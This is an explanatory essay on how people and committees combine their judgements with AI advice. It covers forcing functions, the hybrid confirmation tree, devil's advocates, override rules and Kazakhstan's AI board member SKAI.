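Delayed advice is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement to make people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these functions began in fields such as medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

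In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

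| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants probably lost most of what they gained on the AI's wrong suggestions by doing worse on its correct ones. Having people decide first was not significantly better than making them wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them.

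*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) later reported a similar result with language models. Researchers highlighted uncertain words in the model's answer, added disclaimers or removed the direct answer. Such designs can make people less likely to follow a model instinctively, but the researchers found it harder to get people to use good advice well. All three changes also made the advice seem less helpful.

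Experts may hold on to their first answers even more firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray, and eight had to record their own diagnosis before seeing it.

Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less, reporting 65% of the findings it flagged, compared with 71% for the others. Those who decided first revised 70 of their 10,560 answers and changed their minds in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. The two groups were about equally accurate (90% and 91%), and the AI alone was more accurate than either (94%). Deciding first took no longer, but the radiologists who did so found the AI less useful. With only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a small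 difference in accuracy.

A person who decides before hearing the AI avoids anchoring on its answer but can anchor on her own, though this isn't inevitable. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 70 doctors, using a customised GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources only, 82% when they diagnosed before the AI and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, but doctors did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first.

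In the same trial, doctors who diagnosed first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that they influenced it anyway. A committee that wants two separate judgements therefore has to keep its members' answers out of the AI's input, rather than just ask the AI to ignore them.

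### The hybrid confirmation tree

People who decide before seeing advice often reject it, even when it is good, so a group could combine the human and AI judgements by a fixed rule instead of asking anyone to revise theirs. In a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and an AI system judge a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides.

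In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice before making the final decision. Their 10 datasets contained more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the bowel, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

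The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker.

The two arrangements differ in what happens when the first person and the AI disagree:

| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Share of all cases | Advised people ended up right | Tiebreakers were right |
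|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received AI advice mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right. When the advice contradicted their answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. People acting as tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of cases when it was correct, but rejected it in only 47% of cases when it was wrong.

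So the tree is more accurate because it follows the AI more often, even though it catches fewer of the AI's errors. In 100 cases, it gains about 7.8 correct answers where the AI is right (21 × 0.37) and loses about 4.3 where the AI is wrong (13 × 0.33). The net gain of 3.5 is a little below the measured 4.45, probably because the rates are averages over very different datasets.

On the same figures, a group should prefer ordinary advice if following a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, because the tree's extra errors then do more harm than the ones it avoids.

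When missing a good option and accepting a bad one are not equally harmful, one way to allow for this is to change how readily the AI says yes. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), points out that if the AI always says no, a proposal passes only when both people approve it, whereas if the AI always says yes, one person's approval is enough. Settings in between allow a compromise between the two errors.

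### Why advised people did worse

Berger and colleagues explain the gap using signal detection theory, which separates two possible weaknesses. One is an inability to tell right advice from wrong advice, and the other is a general tendency to accept too much or too little of it. Let H be the share of correct opposing advice that people accept and F the share of wrong opposing advice that they accept. Then

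d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad has a d′ of 0. A positive c means a tendency to reject advice.

With the average rates above, H is 0.34 and F is 0.20, so d′ is about 0.43 and c is about 0.63. For comparison, someone who accepted 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice would have a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. The advised people were poor at recognising good advice and accepted too little of it.

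In four of the datasets, some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, but this did not reliably solve the problem. The tree was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons with explanations, about equal in two and worse in three. All three where it did worse involved detecting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so tiebreakers were nearly guessing.

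The benefit of a tiebreaker depends on how accurate that person is. In the five datasets that tested the same people with and without advice, the least accurate third scored 17 points higher with a tiebreaker from the most accurate third than with AI advice. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, people at every level of accuracy did slightly worse than with AI advice. A hospital could therefore have junior staff make the first judgement and save its best expert for disagreements.

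These results come from recombining answers that people had already given, so the study does not show how a live tree would perform. Real tiebreakers would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which might make them more careful or more anxious. The tree also takes more human work than ordinary advice, with an average of between 1.22 and 1.49 people per case. A fairer test would compare it with an arrangement that devotes the same extra time to the advised person's decision.

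### When the tree beats the AI alone

Let h be the competence of each person and a that of the AI, and suppose all errors are independent. The tree is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability ha.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker is right, with probability h(1 − a)h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker is right, with probability (1 − h)ah.

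Added together, these give

Accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)a

A majority vote among two people and the AI has exactly the same accuracy. The only difference is that the tree skips the second person when her vote could not change the result.

With h at 0.70 and a at 0.90, the accuracy is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.90, or 86.8%. That is higher than one person's 70% and the 78.4% that three people would achieve by majority vote, but lower than the 90% the AI achieves on its own.

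The tree overrules the AI only when both people oppose it, which happens in 13% of cases. The AI is right in 62% of those, so overruling it does more harm than good. The tree beats the AI alone only if two people who agree with each other are more likely to be right than the AI they oppose, which requires

a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

When two people each have a competence of 0.70, an AI with a competence above about 0.845 has a greater log-odds weight than both people combined. This limit is 0.94 when each person's competence is 0.80 and 0.99 when it is 0.90.

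If the people stay at 0.70 while the AI improves, the tree gets more accurate but falls further behind the AI:

| AI's competence | Tree's accuracy | Difference from the AI alone | Cases that need a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78.4% | +8.4 points | 42% |
| 0.80 | 82.6% | +2.6 points | 38% |
| 0.90 | 86.8% | −3.2 points | 34% |
| 0.95 | 88.9% | −6.1 points | 32% |
| 0.99 | 90.6% | −8.4 points | 30% |

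Even with a perfect AI, the tree could not be right more than 91% of the time, because in the other 9% of cases both people would be wrong and would outvote the AI.

Correlated errors can lower the limit further. *The hybrid confirmation tree* tested the rule on six datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets, even where the AI was only slightly better than the people. People tended to make the same mistakes, so a second person who opposed the AI added less evidence than the formula assumes.

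Ordinary advice can have the same shortcoming. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) re-analysed decisions by clinicians who diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer, with and without AI support. Support improved their results by 8.4 points. They still scored 2.1 points below the AI alone, though that difference could be due to chance. A hospital that compared advised staff only with unadvised staff would not notice this shortfall.

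As AI systems improve, the tree will reduce accuracy for more groups. These groups can still have good reasons to judge cases before hearing from the AI. People who work through cases themselves stay in practice, and the hospital can use their recorded answers to compare its staff with the AI. The hospital may also want a person to approve every decision so that someone is accountable for it.

A group could also use the separate judgements to flag cases for review rather than to decide them. In the example with the AI at 0.90, the 13% of cases in which both people oppose the AI contain about half of all its errors. The hospital could investigate those cases further, for instance by asking for missing data, instead of automatically overruling the AI. This would improve on the AI alone only if the hospital could then distinguish the AI's errors from the larger number of cases in which both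 people are wrong. Two people would also have to judge every case, because the hospital could not otherwise know when both opposed the AI.

### Showing people a second opinion

A simpler arrangement leaves one person in charge and shows her a second opinion next to the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments with 1,280 people, who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with advice from an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews.

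In the first experiment, some participants also saw another person's judgement on every review. When that person usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points, but underreliance rose by about 6. Accuracy did not change significantly. Participants seem to have treated any disagreement as a reason to distrust the AI, without working out who was right.

Based on these two figures, constant second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time. That threshold applies only to this task, but Lu and colleagues suggest that second opinions are more likely to reduce accuracy when the AI is more accurate.

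In the second experiment, some participants were told that the same second opinions came from another AI model. This did not significantly change how much they relied on the first model. People may therefore give a second AI's disagreement as much weight as a colleague's, whether or not it deserves that weight.

In the third experiment, participants could request a second opinion, but only about a third ever did. Overall, having the option still increased underreliance. Among the 31 people who requested opinions from someone who usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. This is promising, but the subgroup is small, and people who choose to ask may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. Those who asked also did so only slightly more often when the AI was wrong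 (51%) than when it was right (47%).

In the confirmation tree, nobody has to weigh a second opinion against the AI's. The tiebreaker therefore has to be good at the task itself, but doesn't need the skill at judging advice that someone who sees two conflicting opinions needs.

### From one person to a committee

All of these experiments studied people who judged alone. The procedures are mostly untested in committees, which have problems that a single radiologist does not.

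The most serious problem is the hidden profile. In the earlier example, all four members would privately choose the scanner, and an AI system that had read only the shared file would choose it too. A committee using a confirmation tree would accept this unanimous mistake without discussion.

Members should therefore write down facts before they write down a choice. For the scanner decision, the committee could proceed as follows:

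1. Each member privately lists what they know about both projects, especially anything the others may not have heard.
2. The chair circulates the combined list to the members and gives the same list to the AI system.
3. Each member privately records a choice, a level of confidence and the main reason, and says whether they consulted an AI system.
4. The AI makes its recommendation without access to the members' choices.
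5. The chair reveals all the judgements at the same time, and the committee discusses where they differ.
6. Members vote again, and the minutes record both votes.

The second vote is better informed but no longer independent, because members have heard the AI and each other. If the committee wants to give the AI's vote extra weight, it should apply the formula to the first vote. It could then use the discussion to look for specific reasons to depart from the result, such as a missing fact.

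Recording a choice early may also lead members to defend it as stubbornly as the veterinary radiologists did. They might change their minds more easily if the first vote stayed anonymous, or if they recorded estimates, such as the number of patients each project would treat, instead of a favourite.

A larger committee could imitate the confirmation tree by splitting in two. Suppose six people, each right 65% of the time, form two panels of three, and the second panel meets to break the tie only if the first disagrees with the AI. If their errors are independent, each panel's majority is right 71.8% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the whole arrangement would be right 84.0% of the time, which is better than the AI alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it would be right 88.0% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. The panels would have to stay apart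 until the second had voted, which is difficult when colleagues regularly talk to each other.

All of this takes time. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a mathematical model of these workflows, points out that people who work independently on every case put in the extra time before they know whether they need to. A committee could reserve the full procedure for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and use it on a random sample of the rest. It would have to choose the sample before anyone saw the AI's recommendations, because members who had already read them could no longer give an independent judgement.

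## Ways to object to an AI recommendation

When members have recorded their judgements separately, the chair knows who disagrees with the AI, but the committee still has to find out whether those members are right.

Suppose the hospital's AI system estimates that the scanner would be used for 3,000 patients a year, because that is the average at 40 hospitals that bought one. The head nurse suspects the system used the wrong comparison group. Her hospital is small and short of radiographers, and she thinks most of the 40 are large city hospitals with full teams.

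### What an objector needs

To test her suspicion, the nurse needs to see the data behind the recommendation, in this case a list of the 40 hospitals with their figures. Suppose it shows 30 large hospitals that average 3,500 patients a year and ten small ones that average 1,500. At the small hospitals' average, the scanner would treat 15,000 patients over ten years instead of 30,000, and the clinic is expected to treat more than that, at 16,000.

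She also needs time to get the list and sort it before the vote. Her colleagues have to accept questions about a forecast from someone who isn't a statistician. Since she will sometimes be wrong, she needs protection from blame when her objection delays a good purchase. Finally, a rule has to make the committee respond, because otherwise her colleagues can listen and then vote as they had planned. For example, the rule could require the finance director to answer her point in the minutes before anyone votes.

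Experiments on dissent have usually provided some of these conditions and left out others, which may help explain their mixed results.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its favoured option. The Catholic Church used one from 1587 to 1983 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The role gives a member standing to object and some protection from blame, since everyone knows that objecting is the job, but they also know that the advocate may not believe the argument.

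Two experiments at Berkeley compared sincere dissent with dissent from an assigned devil's advocate. In the first, which Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes, people in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The researchers had scripted every message they received. Participants favoured a low amount, and one supposed colleague argued for a high one. The arguments were identical in both conditions, but the colleague appeared either to believe them or to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. People who faced sincere dissent then listed thoughts on both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their own position.

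Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument and one known to agree with it. Only sincere dissent led people to suggest more and better solutions to a management problem. Even an advocate known to believe the argument did not have this effect, perhaps because people see no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is playing a part.

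These experiments counted thoughts and solutions, so they don't show that sincere dissent leads to more correct decisions. But research on how groups look for information also supports sincere dissent. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three, some of which disagreed from the start. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) likewise report that devil's advocacy reduces this bias, though less than real disagreement does.

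Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that could keep putting money into a losing option. Groups did this less when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may give people who already have doubts a chance to voice them.

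How the advocate argues matters too. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the objector also proposes an alternative. Of the 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to write them.

An AI system told to object resembles an assigned devil's advocate, because members know it would have argued the other side if asked. It might still help by breaking unanimity. A dissent researcher interviewed in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* explains that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so even a mistaken challenger frees others to disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants behaved this way when one AI adviser disagreed with the others.

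### An AI devil's advocate

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of an LLM devil's advocate. The 350 participants formed 120 groups, mostly of three, and predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend. Members first judged each case alone, then saw a prediction from RiskComp, an AI model the researchers built for the experiment. The group then discussed the case and decided by majority.

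The researchers had deliberately given the model a blind spot by excluding Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes from its training data. The model was right in 37.5% of the experiment's cases from this group and 62.5% of the others.

The devil's advocate was GPT-3.5, a language model separate from the model that made the prediction. It challenged either that prediction or the view most members had started with. It either asked three questions at the start or replied to members throughout.

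| What the advocate challenged | When it spoke | Groups | Compared with the 24 groups that had no advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction | Throughout | 28 | More accurate |
| The AI's prediction | At the start | 28 | Followed correct predictions more often (possibly by chance) |
| The majority's view | Throughout | 17 | No significant difference |
| The majority's view | At the start | 23 | No significant difference |

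Accuracy rose by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points for answers that are either right or wrong. The evidence for this gain is weak (p = 0.047), especially because the researchers tested four versions. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, though most people would want a devil's advocate to do this.

The advocate also did not reliably help with the defendants missing from the training data. One version asked a group, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" That was the right question, but neither the group nor the advocate could answer it because they had no information about the training data. Chiang and colleagues suggest that an advocate with this information might do better.

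Groups whose advocate kept challenging the AI wrote about 200 more words than groups without one. They were the most accurate, yet they rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. An organisation that asked only for members' opinions might therefore remove the version that worked best. Members had some reason to be irritated, because the advocate sometimes repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had.

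A newer system had clearer success. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates by pooling what each member knew. GPT-5 followed the chat and decided whether to summarise it, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It was most likely to play devil's advocate when members agreed quickly without discussing alternatives. All three members picked the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with this help and 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

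The experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because nearly everyone also received a summary. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with help were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain may therefore come from persuading a last member to join two colleagues who were already right.

### Counterarguments for a junior member

Objecting is harder for someone whose colleagues control her pay. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, recreated this situation with 48 people in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors", whose instructions led them to prefer one option, and one "junior", whose instructions favored another. The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. In one of two tasks, an AI system questioned the majority's view after every eight messages.

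Juniors rated their satisfaction with the process 4.68 out of 7 when the AI did this, compared with 3.92 when it didn't. But their sense that they could safely disagree rose only from 3.67 to 4.08, which could be due to chance, while the seniors' was about 6. One junior said it helped not to be the only one with a different opinion. A senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it. Juniors questioned whether the extra effort was worthwhile if the decision stayed the same.

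A larger version, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, had 96 participants in 24 groups. It also tested the design in which a junior passes objections through the AI. The AI reworded the objections and posted them as its own, mixed with counterarguments it had generated, so seniors could not tell which ones came from the junior.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also passed on juniors' objections |
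|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Passing objections through the AI made juniors feel worse on all three measures. Seniors admitted they ignored the AI because it wasn't a person, so juniors watched seniors dismiss their arguments and couldn't defend them openly. Objecting this way protected juniors from blame but also took away their standing. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

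The study doesn't independently confirm the benefits of the AI's own counterarguments, because it probably shares 12 groups with the 2025 paper. Several of its figures and interview remarks for that version match the paper's. Only about 12 juniors tried each version. The tasks also had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the seniors were wrong to ignore the objections. Still, the results suggest that a junior member gains more from a rule that makes seniors answer an objection than from a disguise.

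### Who has to give reasons

A rule can favour an AI system without giving it a vote. New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act, in force since 2017, requires judges to consider a risk assessment when they decide on a defendant's pretrial release. A judge whose release order goes against the assessment's recommendation must explain why in the order, but that provision doesn't require an explanation from a judge who follows the recommendation.

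A simple model shows how this affects decisions. Suppose a committee member believes there is a probability q that the AI is wrong about a yes-or-no question, and that both kinds of mistake do the same harm, counted as 1. If an override costs her an extra c in time and effort, she will override only if

q > (1 + c) / 2

With c at 0.2, she has to be 60% sure that the AI is wrong instead of 50%. If she would also suffer a penalty b for a mistaken override, but none for following a mistaken recommendation, the condition becomes

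q > (1 + b + c) / (2 + b)

With b at 1 and c still at 0.2, she has to be 73% sure. If the committee demands equally detailed reasons for following the AI, both choices take the same effort, so c drops out and the threshold falls to 67%. It returns to 50% only if the two kinds of mistake are also treated equally.

People who overrate their own certainty will override the AI too often, so an organisation might want to favour the AI's recommendations. It could do this openly by requiring more votes for an override, rather than by collecting reasons only for overrides. Collecting reasons only for overrides would also leave no record of why people followed the recommendations that turned out to be wrong.

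In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge who considers a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, at sentencing must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Judges therefore have to give reasons even when they agree with the tool.

Requiring reasons for following the AI as well as for overriding it takes more work. The committee that rejected 13 of its AI system's 100 recommendations would write 100 explanations instead of 13. It could instead require reasons only in cases chosen at random, but it has to choose them before members vote and require reasons whichever way they decide. If it explained every override but only a sample of the recommendations it followed, following the AI would still be less work on average.

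Written reasons can also make a group's thinking more one-sided. Frey and Schulz-Hardt report that pressure to justify a decision makes groups look more for supporting information when the decision could prove objectively wrong. Members who follow the AI can copy its explanation. The committee could ask them to include the strongest fact against their choice and one figure they checked themselves.

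### Seven devices for objecting

An organisation can build objection into its procedures so that objecting doesn't depend on one person's courage. The experiments above did not test the following methods, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning about how they should work.

| Device | What triggers it | What it can catch | What it costs | How it becomes routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human veto | An authorised person refuses | An error that only this person recognises | Good recommendations | The person signs without reading |
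| Higher majority | Any vote on a risky option | Errors that leave several members in doubt | Delay and deadlock | Members agree on the count beforehand |
| Recorded minority opinion | A member votes against the result | Errors that show up later | Writing time and exposure | Members use stock phrases that nobody rereads |
| Second AI from another developer | Any expensive recommendation | Errors peculiar to the first system | Fees and false alarms | Members stop checking when the two agree |
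| Planted errors | A coordinator inserts them at random | Reviewers who aren't paying attention | Preparation and some trust | Reviewers learn what planted errors look like |
| Scored override log | Any objection or override | Patterns in people's or the AI's mistakes | Years of follow-up | Everyone enters "professional judgement" |
| Appeal | A person affected by the decision | Facts that the committee didn't have | Staff time and late reversals | The appeal panel consults the same AI |

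**Vetoes and higher majorities.** Suppose each of five members independently objects to 20% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. With an AI that is right 90% of the time on questions with two options, the number of objections needed to reject a recommendation makes a large difference:

| Objections needed | Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 10 | Right recommendations rejected, out of 90 | Mistakes in 100 decisions |
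|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6.7 | 20.4 | 23.6 |
| Two | 2.6 | 2.0 | 9.4 |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.1 | 9.5 |

If any member can veto a recommendation, the committee makes more than twice as many mistakes as the AI alone, which makes 10 in 100 decisions. A better rule might let one objection pause a decision while someone investigates. This would pause about 27 decisions in 100, including two-thirds of the AI's errors. That is probably too many pauses for low-stakes or urgent decisions.

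A committee should require a larger majority for the risky option, whatever the AI recommends. If the committee needs four votes out of five to follow the AI, it is better protected from a bad purchase when the AI recommends buying, but a bad purchase becomes easier when the AI recommends against buying. Requiring four votes for any major purchase avoids this problem.

**Minority opinions and override logs.** A minority opinion is most useful when it contains a prediction that others can check. A member who objects that the AI "overlooked staffing", which is too vague to score, could instead predict that two radiographer posts will still be vacant next June.

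A log should record rejected objections as well as overrides, so that the committee can see which rejected objections were right. It should also record what each objection was about. Four of the committee's 13 overrides were correct. If three of those four concerned staffing, members should take staffing objections seriously even though their overrides do more harm than good overall. With so few cases, though, such a pattern could easily be due to chance.

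**A second AI system.** Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. When the first is wrong, the second makes the same mistake 55% of the time, so comparing their answers reveals 45% of the first system's errors. If their errors were independent, it would reveal 90%.

The committee could instead have two systems argue opposite sides. In one part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people deliberated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each of which had to defend an assigned statement. Members then hear both cases even if the systems would have agreed. But because someone assigned the sides, the disagreement is not evidence that either system is wrong.

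**Planted errors** measure how much reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors and also find six real ones, they have probably missed about six more real ones. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could also be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The coordinator has to withdraw any planted error before someone acts on it, so it is safer to plant errors in practice cases than in live decisions.

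**Appeals.** People affected by a decision often know things that the people who made it don't. A defendant can point out that a risk tool has counted someone else's conviction as his, if he can see what went into the score. But people appeal only against decisions that hurt them. A dangerous defendant whom the tool wrongly rates as low-risk has no reason to complain, so appeals won't correct that kind of error.

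### The wrong comparison group

The head nurse first asks for the list of 40 hospitals. If the supplier refuses, the committee can ask the AI for a new estimate based only on small hospitals with vacant radiographer posts. If it cannot produce one, the committee has good reason to give the AI's original figure less weight.

An AI devil's advocate could suggest the question to someone who hadn't thought of it, but couldn't answer it without the list. A second AI system would help only if it chose its own comparison group. If the hospital gave it the same file of 40 hospitals, it would probably report the same average.

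A pause would give the nurse a week to sort the list. A full veto would let her stop the purchase on suspicion alone, which would be a mistake if most of the 40 hospitals turned out to be small. Requiring a larger majority would help her only if some of her colleagues also had doubts.

If the committee outvotes her, she could record a minority opinion predicting that the scanner will treat fewer than 2,000 patients in its first full year. The result would come too late to affect this purchase, but the committee could use the log to decide whether to trust the AI's next comparison. A coordinator could also add an analysis with an unsuitable comparison group to the practice cases, to see whether anyone else notices this kind of error.

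Patients who expected to use the larger clinic could appeal. They would know how far they have to travel for care, but they probably wouldn't think to ask which hospitals the AI had averaged, so the hospital would have to publish the comparison group with its decision.

The nurse may be wrong even if the list looks as she expected. The ten small hospitals might have bought older scanners, or treated few patients because a larger hospital nearby already had a scanner. In either case, 1,500 patients a year would be too low an estimate for her hospital. The committee could spend an afternoon phoning a few of the ten to ask what had limited their patient numbers.

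## AI systems on boards and in cabinets, and who answers for the decision

Kazakhstan and Albania have each given an AI system a formal place among the people who make decisions. The Kazakh state fund Samruk-Kazyna has had one on its board of directors, with a vote, since 2025, and Albania's prime minister put one in his cabinet. These appointments complicate the expectation that a person will answer anyone who appeals against a decision.

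### SKAI's seat in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, a fund wholly owned by Kazakhstan's government, controls many of the country's largest companies, including its main oil, uranium, railway and electricity businesses. The prime minister chairs its board. On 26 September 2025, the board gained an AI member, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence). Six days later, the fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), described SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and can draw on the board's decisions since 2008.

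SKAI's first board meeting was in October. According to the official account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The account gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for 2025, against 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The earlier figures look odd because there are fewer contracts than producers. This may be an error in the write-up, but a careful director would ask about it. The account mentions that board members asked about project performance and that the fund's chief executive answered, but it mentions no questions to SKAI and no objection from it.

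By the end of 2025 SKAI had taken part in six of the seven meetings held since its election, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI, like the other members, had voted "for" on practically every item. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* also quotes him as saying that each meeting had three to seven items, which makes 18 to 42 votes over six meetings.

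This record is almost no guide to SKAI's judgement, because a program that always voted yes would have produced nearly the same one. Frequent yes votes can be reasonable, since staff and committees usually weed out bad proposals before a board sees them. But SKAI also draws on the board's past decisions, so it may tend to agree with the board's habitual mistakes.

SKAI's vote probably never changed a result. The board decides by simple majority, and for most of the autumn six people sat on it alongside SKAI. A seventh person joined on 20 December and missed the year's last three meetings. When all six people voted, SKAI could change the result only if they split three to three, and they seem to have agreed on almost everything.

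SKAI could have had more influence through its analysis. It writes a conclusion on every item, and a director who reads it before voting may change her mind. Of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, 16 were absentee meetings, in which directors vote without gathering. A written analysis could matter a great deal in those meetings, because there is no in-person discussion that could also sway the directors.

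It is also doubtful whether SKAI should be called "independent". A government ministry owns its language model, and the government is the shareholder that elects the board. The computer it runs on belongs to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. If the board had to decide whether to sell Kazakhtelecom, SKAI would be running on that company's machines. The fund does not count SKAI among its four independent directors, and the three members of its audit committee, which only independent directors may join, are all people.

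### The regulator's objection

An association of minority shareholders, QAMS, asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator whether the appointment was lawful. The regulator replied that only a natural person (a human being) may be a director of a joint-stock company, whoever owns the company. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported the reply on 15 January 2026, as the association had published it.

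The regulator also said that an independent director is supposed to have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility, including a fiduciary duty to act in the company's interest. This reason would still matter if parliament changed the law. The regulator also pointed out that the fund's governance code had no rules on AI.

The seat nevertheless survived into the middle of 2026, at least on paper. In the spring, after the seventh human director had left, Kazinform's *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* counted six board members and left SKAI out. The government then elected another director, and a stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), said that the board "consists of eight people". That total is right only if it includes SKAI, because there were seven human directors. The fund's 2025 sustainability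 report, on the page Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, also lists SKAI as one of eight members, next to the director who joined in April 2026.

Elsewhere the fund describes SKAI as a tool. Its annual report records SKAI's attendance but does not include it among the directors' biographies. The report's statement on governance, Samruk-Kazyna's *Information on Compliance/Non-Compliance with the Code of Corporate Governance*, says only that the board has used "a system based on artificial intelligence technologies" since September 2025, without mentioning a seat, a vote or the regulator's reply.

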